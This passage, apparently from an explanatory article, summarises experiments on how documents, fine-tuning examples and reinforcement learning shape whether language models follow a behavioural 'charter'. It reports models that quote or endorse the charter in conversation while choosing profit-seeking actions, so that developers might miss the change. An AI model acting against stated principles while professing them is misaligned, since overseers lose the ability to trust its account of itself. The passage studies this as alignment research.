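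The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew was the right answer and the charter's choice was wrong. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The paper gives the length of those examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either count they had more effect than documents thousands of times as long. The reverse experiment, with documents about profit and a few examples that favoured the charter, lowered profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

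Documents also had limited success in teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in fine-tuning. With documents about the whole charter, the largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI following them. Tice's documents may have worked so well because they showed an AI making the right choice in situations like those in the test.

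Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In another model, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. With written-out reasoning, some models quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew. Similarly, in OpenAI's result, the documents' influence largely disappeared after reasoning training that rewarded correct answers. Anthropic's gains may have lasted because its wider training also rewards good conduct, though its report doesn't isolate that cause.

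Baines and colleagues studied mainly one artificial game and usually trained one model per condition. They used public methods and expect AI companies to have better ones. Still, their results fit those of Li's team. Documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a few clear examples of the opposite behavior can override their effect. A developer may not notice this change, because the models that had switched to profit-seeking still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before.
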